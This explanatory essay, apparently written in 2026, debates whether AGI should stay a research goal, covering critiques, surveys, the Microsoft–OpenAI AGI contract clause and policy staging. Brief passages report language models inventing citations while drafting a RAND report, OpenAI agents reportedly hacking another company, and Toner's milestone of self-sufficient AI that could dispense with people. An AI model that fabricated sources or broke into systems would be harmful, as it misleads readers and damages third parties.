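They conclude that researchers should stop using AGI as a "north-star goal", a single distant aim that guides the whole field. This conclusion also requires the harm to outweigh any benefits of the goal, which they hardly discuss.

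People fall into the Illusion of Consensus when they use the same word, assume they share a goal, and so never discuss their differences. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) gives the example of a conversation between Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first described AGI as a system that could do basically anything a person does at a computer, but better. After several other definitions, they settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio points out could include calculators and automated telephone switchboards. Disagreement alone is not the problem. For example, researchers widely accept that fairness has incompatible mathematical definitions reflecting different values, so they can discuss which one suits a given case.

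Supercharging Bad Science means pursuing a goal so vague that almost any result counts as progress. For example, one team described a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual setting as evidence of "imagination" without checking whether it resembled human imagination. Researchers also mistake engineering success for confirmation of a scientific theory. Salvaggio gives the example of a bridge that bears its load, which shows that the engineers succeeded but does not confirm a theory that bridges understand gravity.

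A vague goal also makes it harder to tell exploring data from testing a hypothesis. If a team compares two equally good models on 20 unrelated tasks, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is about a 64% chance that at least one task will seem to show a real difference. If the team names one task in advance, the chance is 5%. A team whose only stated goal is AGI has named no task, so it can present whichever result came out well as the one it was looking for.

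Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of "universal intelligence", Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. People usually mean it as praise when they call an ability intelligent, but they disagree about which abilities deserve it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) questions, on evolutionary grounds, whether general intelligence is valuable at all, and recommends that research programmes and funders explain why they think it is.

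In a Goal Lottery, luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit. The name echoes the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for how chips suited to parallel processing helped deep learning prevail in the 2010s. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a Goal Lottery when researchers pursue top scores on popular tests, which bring reputation and money but are weak evidence of usefulness. They are sceptical even of Chollet's tests, because media attention turns them into another ranking on which researchers compete.

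Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. The shortcut here is relying on a tool's generality and putting off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its ability to handle data unlike its training data, and note that most papers leave the meaning unspecified. Margaret Mitchell told Tech Policy Press that developers train models on newspapers, blog posts and fan fiction, call the result general, and never examine what is in it. Salvaggio gives an example from outside the laboratory, of experts who would use more energy now in the hope that AGI will explain how to solve the climate crisis.

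The last trap, Normalized Exclusion, is the habit of setting goals without affected communities, experts in other subjects, or researchers who lack the computing power to take part. Labour unions have had little say in AGI, although its promoters expect it to transform work. Beliefs also affect who enters the field, since students rarely train for a career that they think impossible or undesirable. Many researchers share part of this concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 of them in mid-2024, and a majority thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

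### Whether a better definition would be enough

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms. They also recommend that researchers pursue many goals by many routes, for example by spreading computing power more evenly among projects, and that they let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data.

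The case for pursuing many routes rests partly on probability. Suppose a field can put all its money into one approach with a 30% chance of success, or divide it among five independent approaches with a 20% chance each. Dividing the money gives about a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. But if every approach needs a very large training run, a fifth of the money might not pay for any of them, and the field would do better to fund only one. The case for many routes is therefore strongest where good experiments are cheap. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a single shared goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be for collective action on climate change, but they would not start from that assumption.

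They also consider the more moderate response of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They concede that Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI ease some of the problems, because the scheme separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks, and standards based on it could specify openly which risks they address. They cannot rule out that such efforts will work.

They nevertheless reject this response for three reasons. First, it conflicts with their recommendations, because people usually adopt AGI as a goal to have one unifying vision. This will not persuade anyone who doubts the recommendations, and it overstates the conflict, since a laboratory can have both a distant goal and very specific projects. Second, and more convincingly, they argue that "intelligence" and "generality" have attractive associations that no definition can remove, so interested parties will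 keep using the words to ask for power and resources. The record supports them. Google DeepMind published carefully defined levels of AGI in 2023, yet two years later the head of OpenAI was still calling AGI a very sloppy term. Third, they think that if the field needs an overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

### How much of the problem is due to AGI

Dropping AGI as a goal would help only with problems that the goal causes or worsens. One way to identify these is to imagine the same researchers organised around another large goal, such as curing cancer.

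| Trap | Would a goal like curing cancer bring it too? | What AGI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | Partly: people may differ over what counts as a cure | People also differ over what they are trying to build |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Yes, wherever positive results bring rewards | Claims of progress are harder to refute |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Less, because the purpose is openly to help patients | The word "intelligence" implies approval |
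| Goal Lottery | Yes, because funding and available tools steer all research | Little |
| Generality Debt | Hardly: a drug's makers must say what it treats | Most of the trap |
| Normalized Exclusion | Partly, because large trials are expensive | A claim to cover every field, so more experts are left out |

Generality Debt is the trap most clearly tied to AGI. Salvaggio says the Goal Lottery is not exclusive to AGI, and Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Tech Policy Press that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. Both statements are consistent with the paper, which claims only that AGI makes the traps worse. But they limit how much researchers could gain by dropping the goal, since a laboratory that gave up AGI and kept chasing test scores would still be doing bad science.

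The paper also doesn't measure how much the goal of AGI worsens these traps. It supports each one with examples and earlier studies, many of which concern AI research in general. A direct test would compare papers that present their results as steps towards AGI with similar papers that do not, and check how often other teams could reproduce the results. If the rates were the same, the third premise would lose much of its support.

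### The 77% survey

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a society of AI researchers, 77% gave priority to systems with an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% chose "the direct pursuit of AGI", according to the summary that O'Donovan and colleagues quote. People cite the 77% figure in support of replacement. AAAI surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses. About 20% of the respondents were students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. By region, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

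The wording makes the result hard to interpret. Few people would choose a system with an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and someone who thinks AGI could be acceptably safe has to pick between two things they want. "Direct pursuit" could also put off people who favour reaching AGI by gradual steps. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* paraphrases the rejected option as "a race to AGI", which is even easier to reject. The answers show that most respondents would not put AGI ahead of safety and usefulness, but not that most would drop it as a goal, let alone stop the research.

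The sample is another reason for caution. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 77% may describe far fewer than 475 people, and those with strong opinions on AGI were probably more likely to answer. Only about a fifth of respondents came from corporate research, although companies are building the most advanced systems.

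In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This could explain some of the reluctance to pursue AGI directly, because people rarely prioritise a goal they think current methods cannot reach. The responses predate the advances of 2026, and a new survey might find different answers to both questions.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is much larger, though under 8% of the people invited completed it. It found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind.

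### Goals that could replace AGI

A substitute goal is worth having only if it would change what researchers do. The laboratory in the earlier example had to choose between better long-term memory, more reliable office assistants and more dexterous robot hands, and the goal of building AGI was not enough to decide between them.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose one replacement for AGI. A system has Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. The measure is how quickly it acquires new skills.

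Researchers who adopted this goal would measure how quickly a system learns a new ability instead of checking it against a list of abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues also want research to explore a wider variety of designs. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which predict how a situation will develop so that the system can plan. A laboratory with this goal would probably fund work on memory if that helped its system learn other skills faster.

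Goldfeder and colleagues reject AGI partly because they think human intelligence is not general. They argue that we call Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, good at chess only because we compare him with other people. Programs on ordinary computers play far better. Demis Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether matching the human range of abilities is a useful goal.

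Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument for specialisation on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. They add that tasks can compete for a model's capacity, so that training on one harms performance on another. They conclude that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AIs. But the problems people care about are a small part of all possible problems, and one method might be good at most of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match a specialist if it had specialised parts, in which case a user would still have one system that does both jobs.

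They also doubt that models that write one fragment of text at a time are a promising approach, because small errors compound over a long task, as in the accounting program described earlier. But that calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. By August 2026 models were completing software tasks that take a professional a full day, so either their error rates are very low or, more plausibly, they correct many of their errors.

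SAI has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, and exceeding people is a higher bar than matching them. They also leave "useful" undefined, so two laboratories could again rank their projects in opposite orders. Their measure is more promising than their definition, and ARC-AGI-3 already tests something close to it. But ARC Prize reports that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, scores 100% on that test when run on OpenAI's own settings, which gives little support to specialisation.

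Other critics of the race to AGI would keep it as a distant aim. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes a missing stage between narrow and general AI and calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature, because AGI would depend on intermediate abilities that researchers have not yet developed. It calls this position "anti-shortcut" rather than anti-AGI. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) takes a version of the focusing view: it recommends groups of specialised systems that work together, but keeps AGI as a "useful reference point" for how broad their combined abilities should be.

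Toner recommends that anyone who expects AGI to transform the world should name the particular milestone they have in mind and explain why it matters. She suggests four:

- AI research without any human work, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore dispense with them
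- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should change how people treat it

Toner offers these milestones as events to watch for, not as aims. Few people would want a laboratory to set out to build AI that could do without humanity. Researchers could divide the work of preparation by milestone, with economists studying adaptability, engineers tracking which parts of the chip and energy supply still need people, and philosophers working on moral status. The milestones would help a laboratory choose its next project only if it was already trying to reach one of them. They also vary in precision. A company can check how much human work remains in its research, but moral status is at least as hard to recognise as AGI.

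Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest replacing AGI with benefit to people as the goal of research. Researchers would then begin with a need and ask whether AI could meet it. Margaret Mitchell once worked at an assistive technology company where the goal was to help people and AGI played no part. A laboratory with this goal might choose the robot hands if it had found disabled users who needed them, and it could test whether the hands helped. As a goal for a whole field, though, benefit is just as contested as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard open disagreement about it as healthy and hope that democratic procedures could resolve it. The goal also excludes very little. OpenAI's stated mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, so the company could adopt the new goal without changing any of its projects.

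### The defence of a general goal

General systems have produced results in many fields at once, which is hard to explain if generality is a mistake. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People also use Claude models to write software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and, with suitable settings, completed every level of a game it had not seen before. Neither company built its model only for mathematics. If developers had followed the advice to concentrate on specialist systems, they might have needed a separate one for each achievement.

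These successes are better evidence for general methods than for AGI as a goal. A company that wanted one product for many kinds of customer would have built a general model even without aiming for AGI. The examples are also all work done on a computer, much of which people or programs can check.

A shared goal can also help people discuss risks before the systems exist. People have asked for decades what happens if AGI research succeeds, but the SAI proposal directs researchers towards faster learning without leading them to ask the same question. O'Donovan and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this benefit when they asked researchers to name their single greatest worry about AI. Existential risk or alignment (making AI pursue what people intend) was mentioned by 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable, compared with 1% of those who did not.

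Critics fear that talk of AGI distracts people from present harms. But in this survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%). They were much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%) and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The percentages are small, and the survey cannot show that belief in AGI caused these differences. It does suggest that the idea can make people more alert to some risks but also less suspicious of exaggeration, which is one of the effects Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear.

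In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, responds to a different criticism. He describes critics of what they call the AGI ideology, who say that talking about AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine other kinds of AI. Dafoe replies that reformers should not work from a "naive model of what's possible". He says they should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect, because in some situations competition will cancel it out.

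Dafoe's explanation is that people can ignore a new technology only until a rival gains an advantage from it. The others must then adopt it or lose resources to the rival. In his words, "it's military economic competition that forces us through" the door that technology opens. This can happen even when the technology makes most people worse off. Dafoe says the median person's health and welfare probably declined for a long period after the agricultural revolution, yet farming spread.

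This is a good reason to doubt that critics could stop the development of powerful AI by renaming the goal, but a weaker reason to keep AGI as the goal. Competition rewards systems that make money or win wars, and those need not match people at most cognitive tasks. If automated programming gives a company an advantage, its rivals will want to automate programming too, whether or not they believe in AGI. Dafoe also works for one of the competitors, which gives him a close view of the pressure and an interest in presenting it as hard to resist.

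### Whether democracies should allow the pursuit

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that citizens should decide whether anyone builds AGI at all. They observe that public debate has concentrated on guardrails, rules that limit AI's harms while companies continue to develop it. They think democracies should also have to approve AGI before it is built, because it could reshape the economy, politics and culture, and a few people at very few companies are currently choosing it for everyone. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology.

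The comparison with cloning is weaker if Dafoe is right about competition. A country that bans cloning gives its rivals no obvious military or economic advantage, whereas a country that gives up AGI might. Restraint would then require the main competitors to agree. Lazar and Pascal could still answer that countries can choose restraint even if the choice is hard, and that citizens should be the ones to weigh the danger of falling behind.

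Even if the public did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal doubt that companies could build it democratically by consulting people. They argue that the companies would still control the agenda, and that once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, the need for a return will outweigh the public interest where the two conflict. They would add strong democratic oversight and a publicly funded research programme, an AI "public option". They think the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme to give researchers computing power, could lead to such a programme, but only with at least ten times the commitment.

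They also argue that AGI could end democracy even if it did exactly what people asked. A system better than most people at every cognitive task would probably be better at governing. Clubs, workplaces and public agencies would be tempted to let it apply their rules, then write them, and eventually set their priorities. People would keep the formal power to overrule it but would seldom use it, as decades of experience with automation suggest. How soon this temptation would arise depends on the definition of AGI. A system at the level of the median adult would not obviously run a central bank better than its current experts, though it might be cheap enough to take over much routine administration.

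Lazar's later slides, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, are less one-sided. He describes liberal democratic institutions as already sliding into crises that reinforce each other. AI might bring authoritarian rule or something worse, but it might also be the best hope of escape.

A vote on AGI would need a question that voters understood in the same way. If the ballot asked whether companies may pursue AGI, some citizens would be voting on a better office assistant and others on a machine that governs them, and a company could later claim that its system was not what they had voted on. Citizens could give a clearer answer about specific powers, such as whether an AI system may decide criminal cases or set a public budget. Lazar and Pascal could accept such votes too, but they would not settle whether companies may build AGI, because a parliament would have to decide whether to let an AI set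 its budget only after someone had built a system that might do it well.

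## What happened when investment was tied to the arrival of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract that depended on the word "AGI", which they might understand differently, as voters might. From 2019, the contract allowed OpenAI to withhold some of its technology from Microsoft once OpenAI reached AGI. This put the endpoint view into practice, because each company's rights depended on a recognisable threshold. Much of the contract was confidential, so its history comes from the companies' announcements, press reports and court documents.

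### The original clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed money for computing power, but building a product would have meant changing its focus. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

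The contract's definition of AGI became public only in 2026, when the document was an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), AGI meant "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter has almost the same wording but refers to "systems". The difference could matter in court, because several specialised programs might together outperform people at most work even if no single one did. OpenAI's announcement of the deal had described AGI differently, as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert.

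In 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's statement that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide whether the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. If the board had declared AGI, OpenAI would have had sole control of its most valuable technology and Microsoft would have gained nothing. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* explains that the AGI clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of AGI, but also gave the board a way to leave the contract or a threat to use in renegotiation. The commentator M.G. Siegler calls the board's role a huge conflict of interest.

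Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests the clause was probably an easy concession in 2019. Court documents examined by GeekWire support this. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected the real money to come from Azure, the company's cloud computing service.

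### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total. Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the definition based on valuable work.

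The press reports do not mention a change in who would decide whether AGI had been reached, and accounts from 2025 still gave that decision to OpenAI's board. Declaring AGI would still have given OpenAI control of its technology, but probably much later, since the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test mainly protected Microsoft. According to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, a Microsoft memo from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. If the memo and the reported test are both accurate, OpenAI could not have cut Microsoft off until OpenAI's systems could earn roughly what Microsoft hoped to receive.

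The reported test measured a system's ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast its earnings, possibly before OpenAI had sold it. Actual profits would have been easier to count, but they are a poor measure of ability. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in a chatbot that nobody considers AGI, or build AGI and earn little because its rivals sell something similar.

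### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, partly to prepare for a possible stock market listing. It needed approval from Microsoft, whose 2019 investment came with an effective veto over major decisions. In June, The Decoder cited a report by The Information that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Landymore writes in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* that OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust suit. The clause had contributed to a serious dispute before anyone had declared AGI.

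The companies reached a compromise, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, valued at $135 billion, and could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if they were AGI.

Both companies still had something to gain from a declaration. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue (about 20%, according to Reuters), and OpenAI's models would no longer be exclusive to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose money but gain more freedom. It could already build AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology, it had to stay within limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI.

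The panel reduced the board's conflict of interest but did not settle what AGI meant. Siegler asked who would sit on it, and how its members could define AGI when nobody else could. Large sums could have depended on when the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $50 billion, Microsoft's 20% share would be $10 billion a year, so verifying AGI two years earlier would cost Microsoft $20 billion.

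On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the news did not change the terms of their relationship (OpenAI, 2026). Willison quotes them as saying that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. OpenAI and the panel therefore kept their roles, and each company had the same interest as before in whether AGI was declared. The contract was still secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would have to apply the $100 billion test.

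### The new terms of April 2026

Two months later the companies replaced most of the known conditions with fixed dates. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
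| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, with a total cap |
| Cloud services for selling access to models | Azure only, until AGI | Any, though normally Azure first |

Neither company explicitly announced that the clause had ended. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and noted that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The inference is strong for the payments and the licence to models, which now have fixed end dates. It is weaker for the research methods, because the companies could have kept an AGI condition there without announcing it. Under the published terms, nobody has to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and neither side gains from declaring that it has. The companies might still argue about which revenue counts towards the cap, but accountants can settle that more easily.

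The companies had commercial reasons for the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud prompted the negotiations, because Microsoft feared the plan would break their contract. OpenAI gained the right to use any cloud service and a limit on its payments. Microsoft no longer had to give OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Both companies could have wanted these changes even if they had agreed on what AGI meant.

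But Amazon's plans do not explain why the companies separated the payments from technological progress, since they could have ended Azure's exclusivity and kept the panel. Microsoft cited "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new terms, and Reuters had pointed out a few weeks earlier that whether the revenue payments continued would greatly affect OpenAI's finances as it prepared to sell shares. The vague threshold was therefore probably part of the reason, though the public evidence does not show how large a part.

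### What makes a good contractual trigger

A trigger is an observable event that people tie a decision to in advance. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments in exchange for accepting losses if a disaster occurs. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Newer bonds tend to use measurements as triggers, such as the wind speed at a named place. Similarly, a company that buys an experimental drug may agree to pay more if the US regulator approves it by a certain date.

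Wind speed is a clear trigger, but it does not measure damage, so a storm could destroy a town while the wind at the measuring station stays just below the limit. Drug approval requires expert judgement, but the regulator has established procedures and does not work for the buyer or the seller. An AGI panel could have worked similarly if the companies had agreed on the tests, the permitted tools and the rule for combining scores. Without that agreement, the panel would have had to define AGI and apply the definition at the same time.

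The history of the clause is good evidence that a contested threshold works poorly as a contract trigger when the parties have opposing interests. It is weaker evidence against precise capability thresholds, which the companies apparently never tried. OpenAI also never formally declared AGI, so no panel had to test a system. The vagueness may have helped in 2019 by letting the companies sign a contract without first agreeing on what AGI was.

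Calendar dates avoid arguments over whether AGI has arrived, but they do not measure capability. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it for about four years, but by 2035 Microsoft's licence will have expired. The original clause was meant to keep AGI out of ordinary commercial use whenever it arrived, and the companies gave up that protection for certainty.

### The Musk trial

A court had a chance to consider the definition in 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued the company and Sam Altman in 2024, alleging that they had broken their commitment to keep it a nonprofit. In a complaint reprinted by HackerNoon, he claimed that OpenAI had reached "the threshold of AGI" and then locked down its technology for gain. He cited Microsoft scientists who had described GPT-4 as an early but incomplete version of AGI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk recalled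 at the trial early discussions in which the for-profit arm would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out".

The jury decided that Musk had waited too long to sue for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026), so the verdict did not depend on what AGI means. His claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the breach then failed too. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The trial made the 2019 definition public but did not establish how a court would apply it, or whether GPT-4 or any later system met it.

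### Company leaders' retreat from the term

While the companies were renegotiating, several technology leaders distanced themselves from the word "AGI", as Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports. In August 2025 Altman called it "not a super useful term". Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, described AGI as marketing "hypnosis". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called the term "outdated". Gizmodo suspects that they were backing away from it because language models could not reach AGI, but results from 2026 have made that explanation much less convincing.

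Altman also began to describe AGI as gradual, saying in October 2025 that it would be a "process over a number of years that we're in the middle of", according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. He thought a goal of building an automated AI researcher by a set date was more useful than trying to satisfy everyone with a definition. This is close to the replacement view, although OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still depended on AGI at the time.

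Altman had become less willing to define AGI, but he still expected it soon. He told Forbes in early 2026 that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as a "spiritual" statement, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reports that he also said that February that AGI felt "pretty close at this point".

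Commercial interests may have influenced what the two chief executives said. Microsoft would lose money if OpenAI declared AGI, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella set a very high standard for it. He dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking" and suggested that the real test was 10% growth in the world economy. OpenAI would gain from a declaration, and Altman was more willing to say that AGI was close. His retraction in Forbes does not fit this pattern, and both men may simply have believed what they said.

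### Three ways to plan an investment

An investor who sees AGI as an endpoint might bet on when it will arrive. One who treats AGI as a direction, or who would drop the term, could invest in stages as a company demonstrates particular abilities. Investors with any of these three views who are unsure when AGI will arrive can also spread their money across companies that would do well on different timelines.

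Suppose an investor has $100 million and believes there is a 30% chance that AGI, on a fixed definition, will arrive by the end of 2028. Shares in an AI company will be worth four times today's price if it does, and nothing if it doesn't. The investor could choose one of these plans:

- Put the whole $100 million into the company now.
- Invest $20 million now and the other $80 million only if the company passes a test in 2027. It has a 40% chance of passing. If it passes, the share price doubles and the chance of AGI by 2028 rises to 60%. If it fails, that chance falls to 10%.
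- Put $25 million into the company, keep $50 million in cash, and put $25 million into a firm that will be worth 1.5 times as much if AGI has not arrived by 2028 and nothing if it has.

| Plan | Value if AGI arrives by 2028 | Value if it does not | Average value | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the date | $400m | $0 | $120m | 70% |
| Staged funding | $240m after a pass, $160m after a failure | $0 after a pass, $80m after a failure | About $110m | 16% |
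| Spread across timelines | $150m | $87.5m | About $106m | 0% |

The bet on the date has the highest average value only because of the numbers chosen here. If the true chance of AGI by 2028 were 20%, its average value would fall to $80 million. Staged funding depends on a good test. For example, if the chance of AGI stayed at 30% whether the company passed or failed, the average value would be about $91 million, and the investor would do better to keep the cash. The spread investment needs the least knowledge about AGI, but it earns the least if AGI arrives early.

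Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (February 2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. Reaching the AGI milestone would have triggered a payment to OpenAI, whereas under the Microsoft clause AGI would have ended the investor's rights. Either arrangement would have given OpenAI a reason to declare AGI.

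Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) refers only to "specified milestones" or a US listing, with a deadline of 31 December 2028, though Amazon could choose to invest earlier. According to GeekWire, the published agreement omits the definition of the milestone, so the public cannot check whether it involved AGI. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* that Amazon had paid the full amount by August, although OpenAI had not listed its shares. The payment does not prove that OpenAI reached AGI, or even that it met a milestone, because Amazon could have paid voluntarily.

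Microsoft has diversified across AI companies more than across possible dates for AGI. GeekWire reports that Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic in 2025 and kept its stake in OpenAI. It may also try to build AGI itself. According to Quartz (2026), a Microsoft executive testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI. That is less than the $13 billion Microsoft invested, but its stake was valued at ten times the investment in October 2025, before any panel had verified AGI.

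## What each view means for government policy

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with calendar dates because they were mainly dividing money between themselves. A government that relied on dates might restrict companies that had built nothing dangerous, or act years after a company had built something dangerous. It has to tie its decisions to something it can observe, and the three views of AGI differ on what that should be. On the endpoint view, AGI is a single event, and a government can prepare by trying to reach it first, banning it or keeping emergency laws ready. On the focusing view, a government would use AGI as a scenario to plan for and adjust the rules as AI develops. On the replacement view, each rule should depend on the particular danger or benefit it concerns.

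### Matching policies to stages

Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, define AGI much as OpenAI does, but they do not advise governments to wait for it. They distinguish three stages that can come at different times. The capability stage begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The deployment stage begins when people put that ability into widely used products. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

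Sarma and colleagues match different policies to these stages:

- Security and safety rules should follow demonstrated abilities. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. Government testers therefore need access to models before release.
- Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should run continuously, whatever the latest forecasts say. Research programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is expensive.
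- Labour policy can follow observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity. But governments need years to fund better unemployment insurance, expand retraining and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, so they have to build this machinery before the losses appear.

The advice on labour is the least secure, because it assumes that disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues accept that retraining might fail if AI quickly automated a large part of office work, because there would be no comparable jobs to retrain for. The categories also overlap. An ability to find flaws in software is a security concern, but it also helps defenders, so officials have to ask both whether the ability exists and whether it gives attackers an advantage in practice.

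Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the RAND report, and the researchers directed and revised the drafts. The models sometimes invented citations or overstated what a source claimed, so every co-author checked every reference. The report's age is a bigger problem than its use of AI, because readers can judge the reasoning for themselves. Its table of AI abilities, from February 2026, rates the best models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and lists their ability to carry out complex security operations alone as limited. In July OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, and by November GPT-6.2 had almost mastered ARC-AGI-2. The table went out of date within months, which supports the report's warning that annual assessments may be too slow.

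### How definitions affected advice in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise about advising a government that believed AGI was close. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion, and participants considered options from their staffs before recommending a response to the US president.

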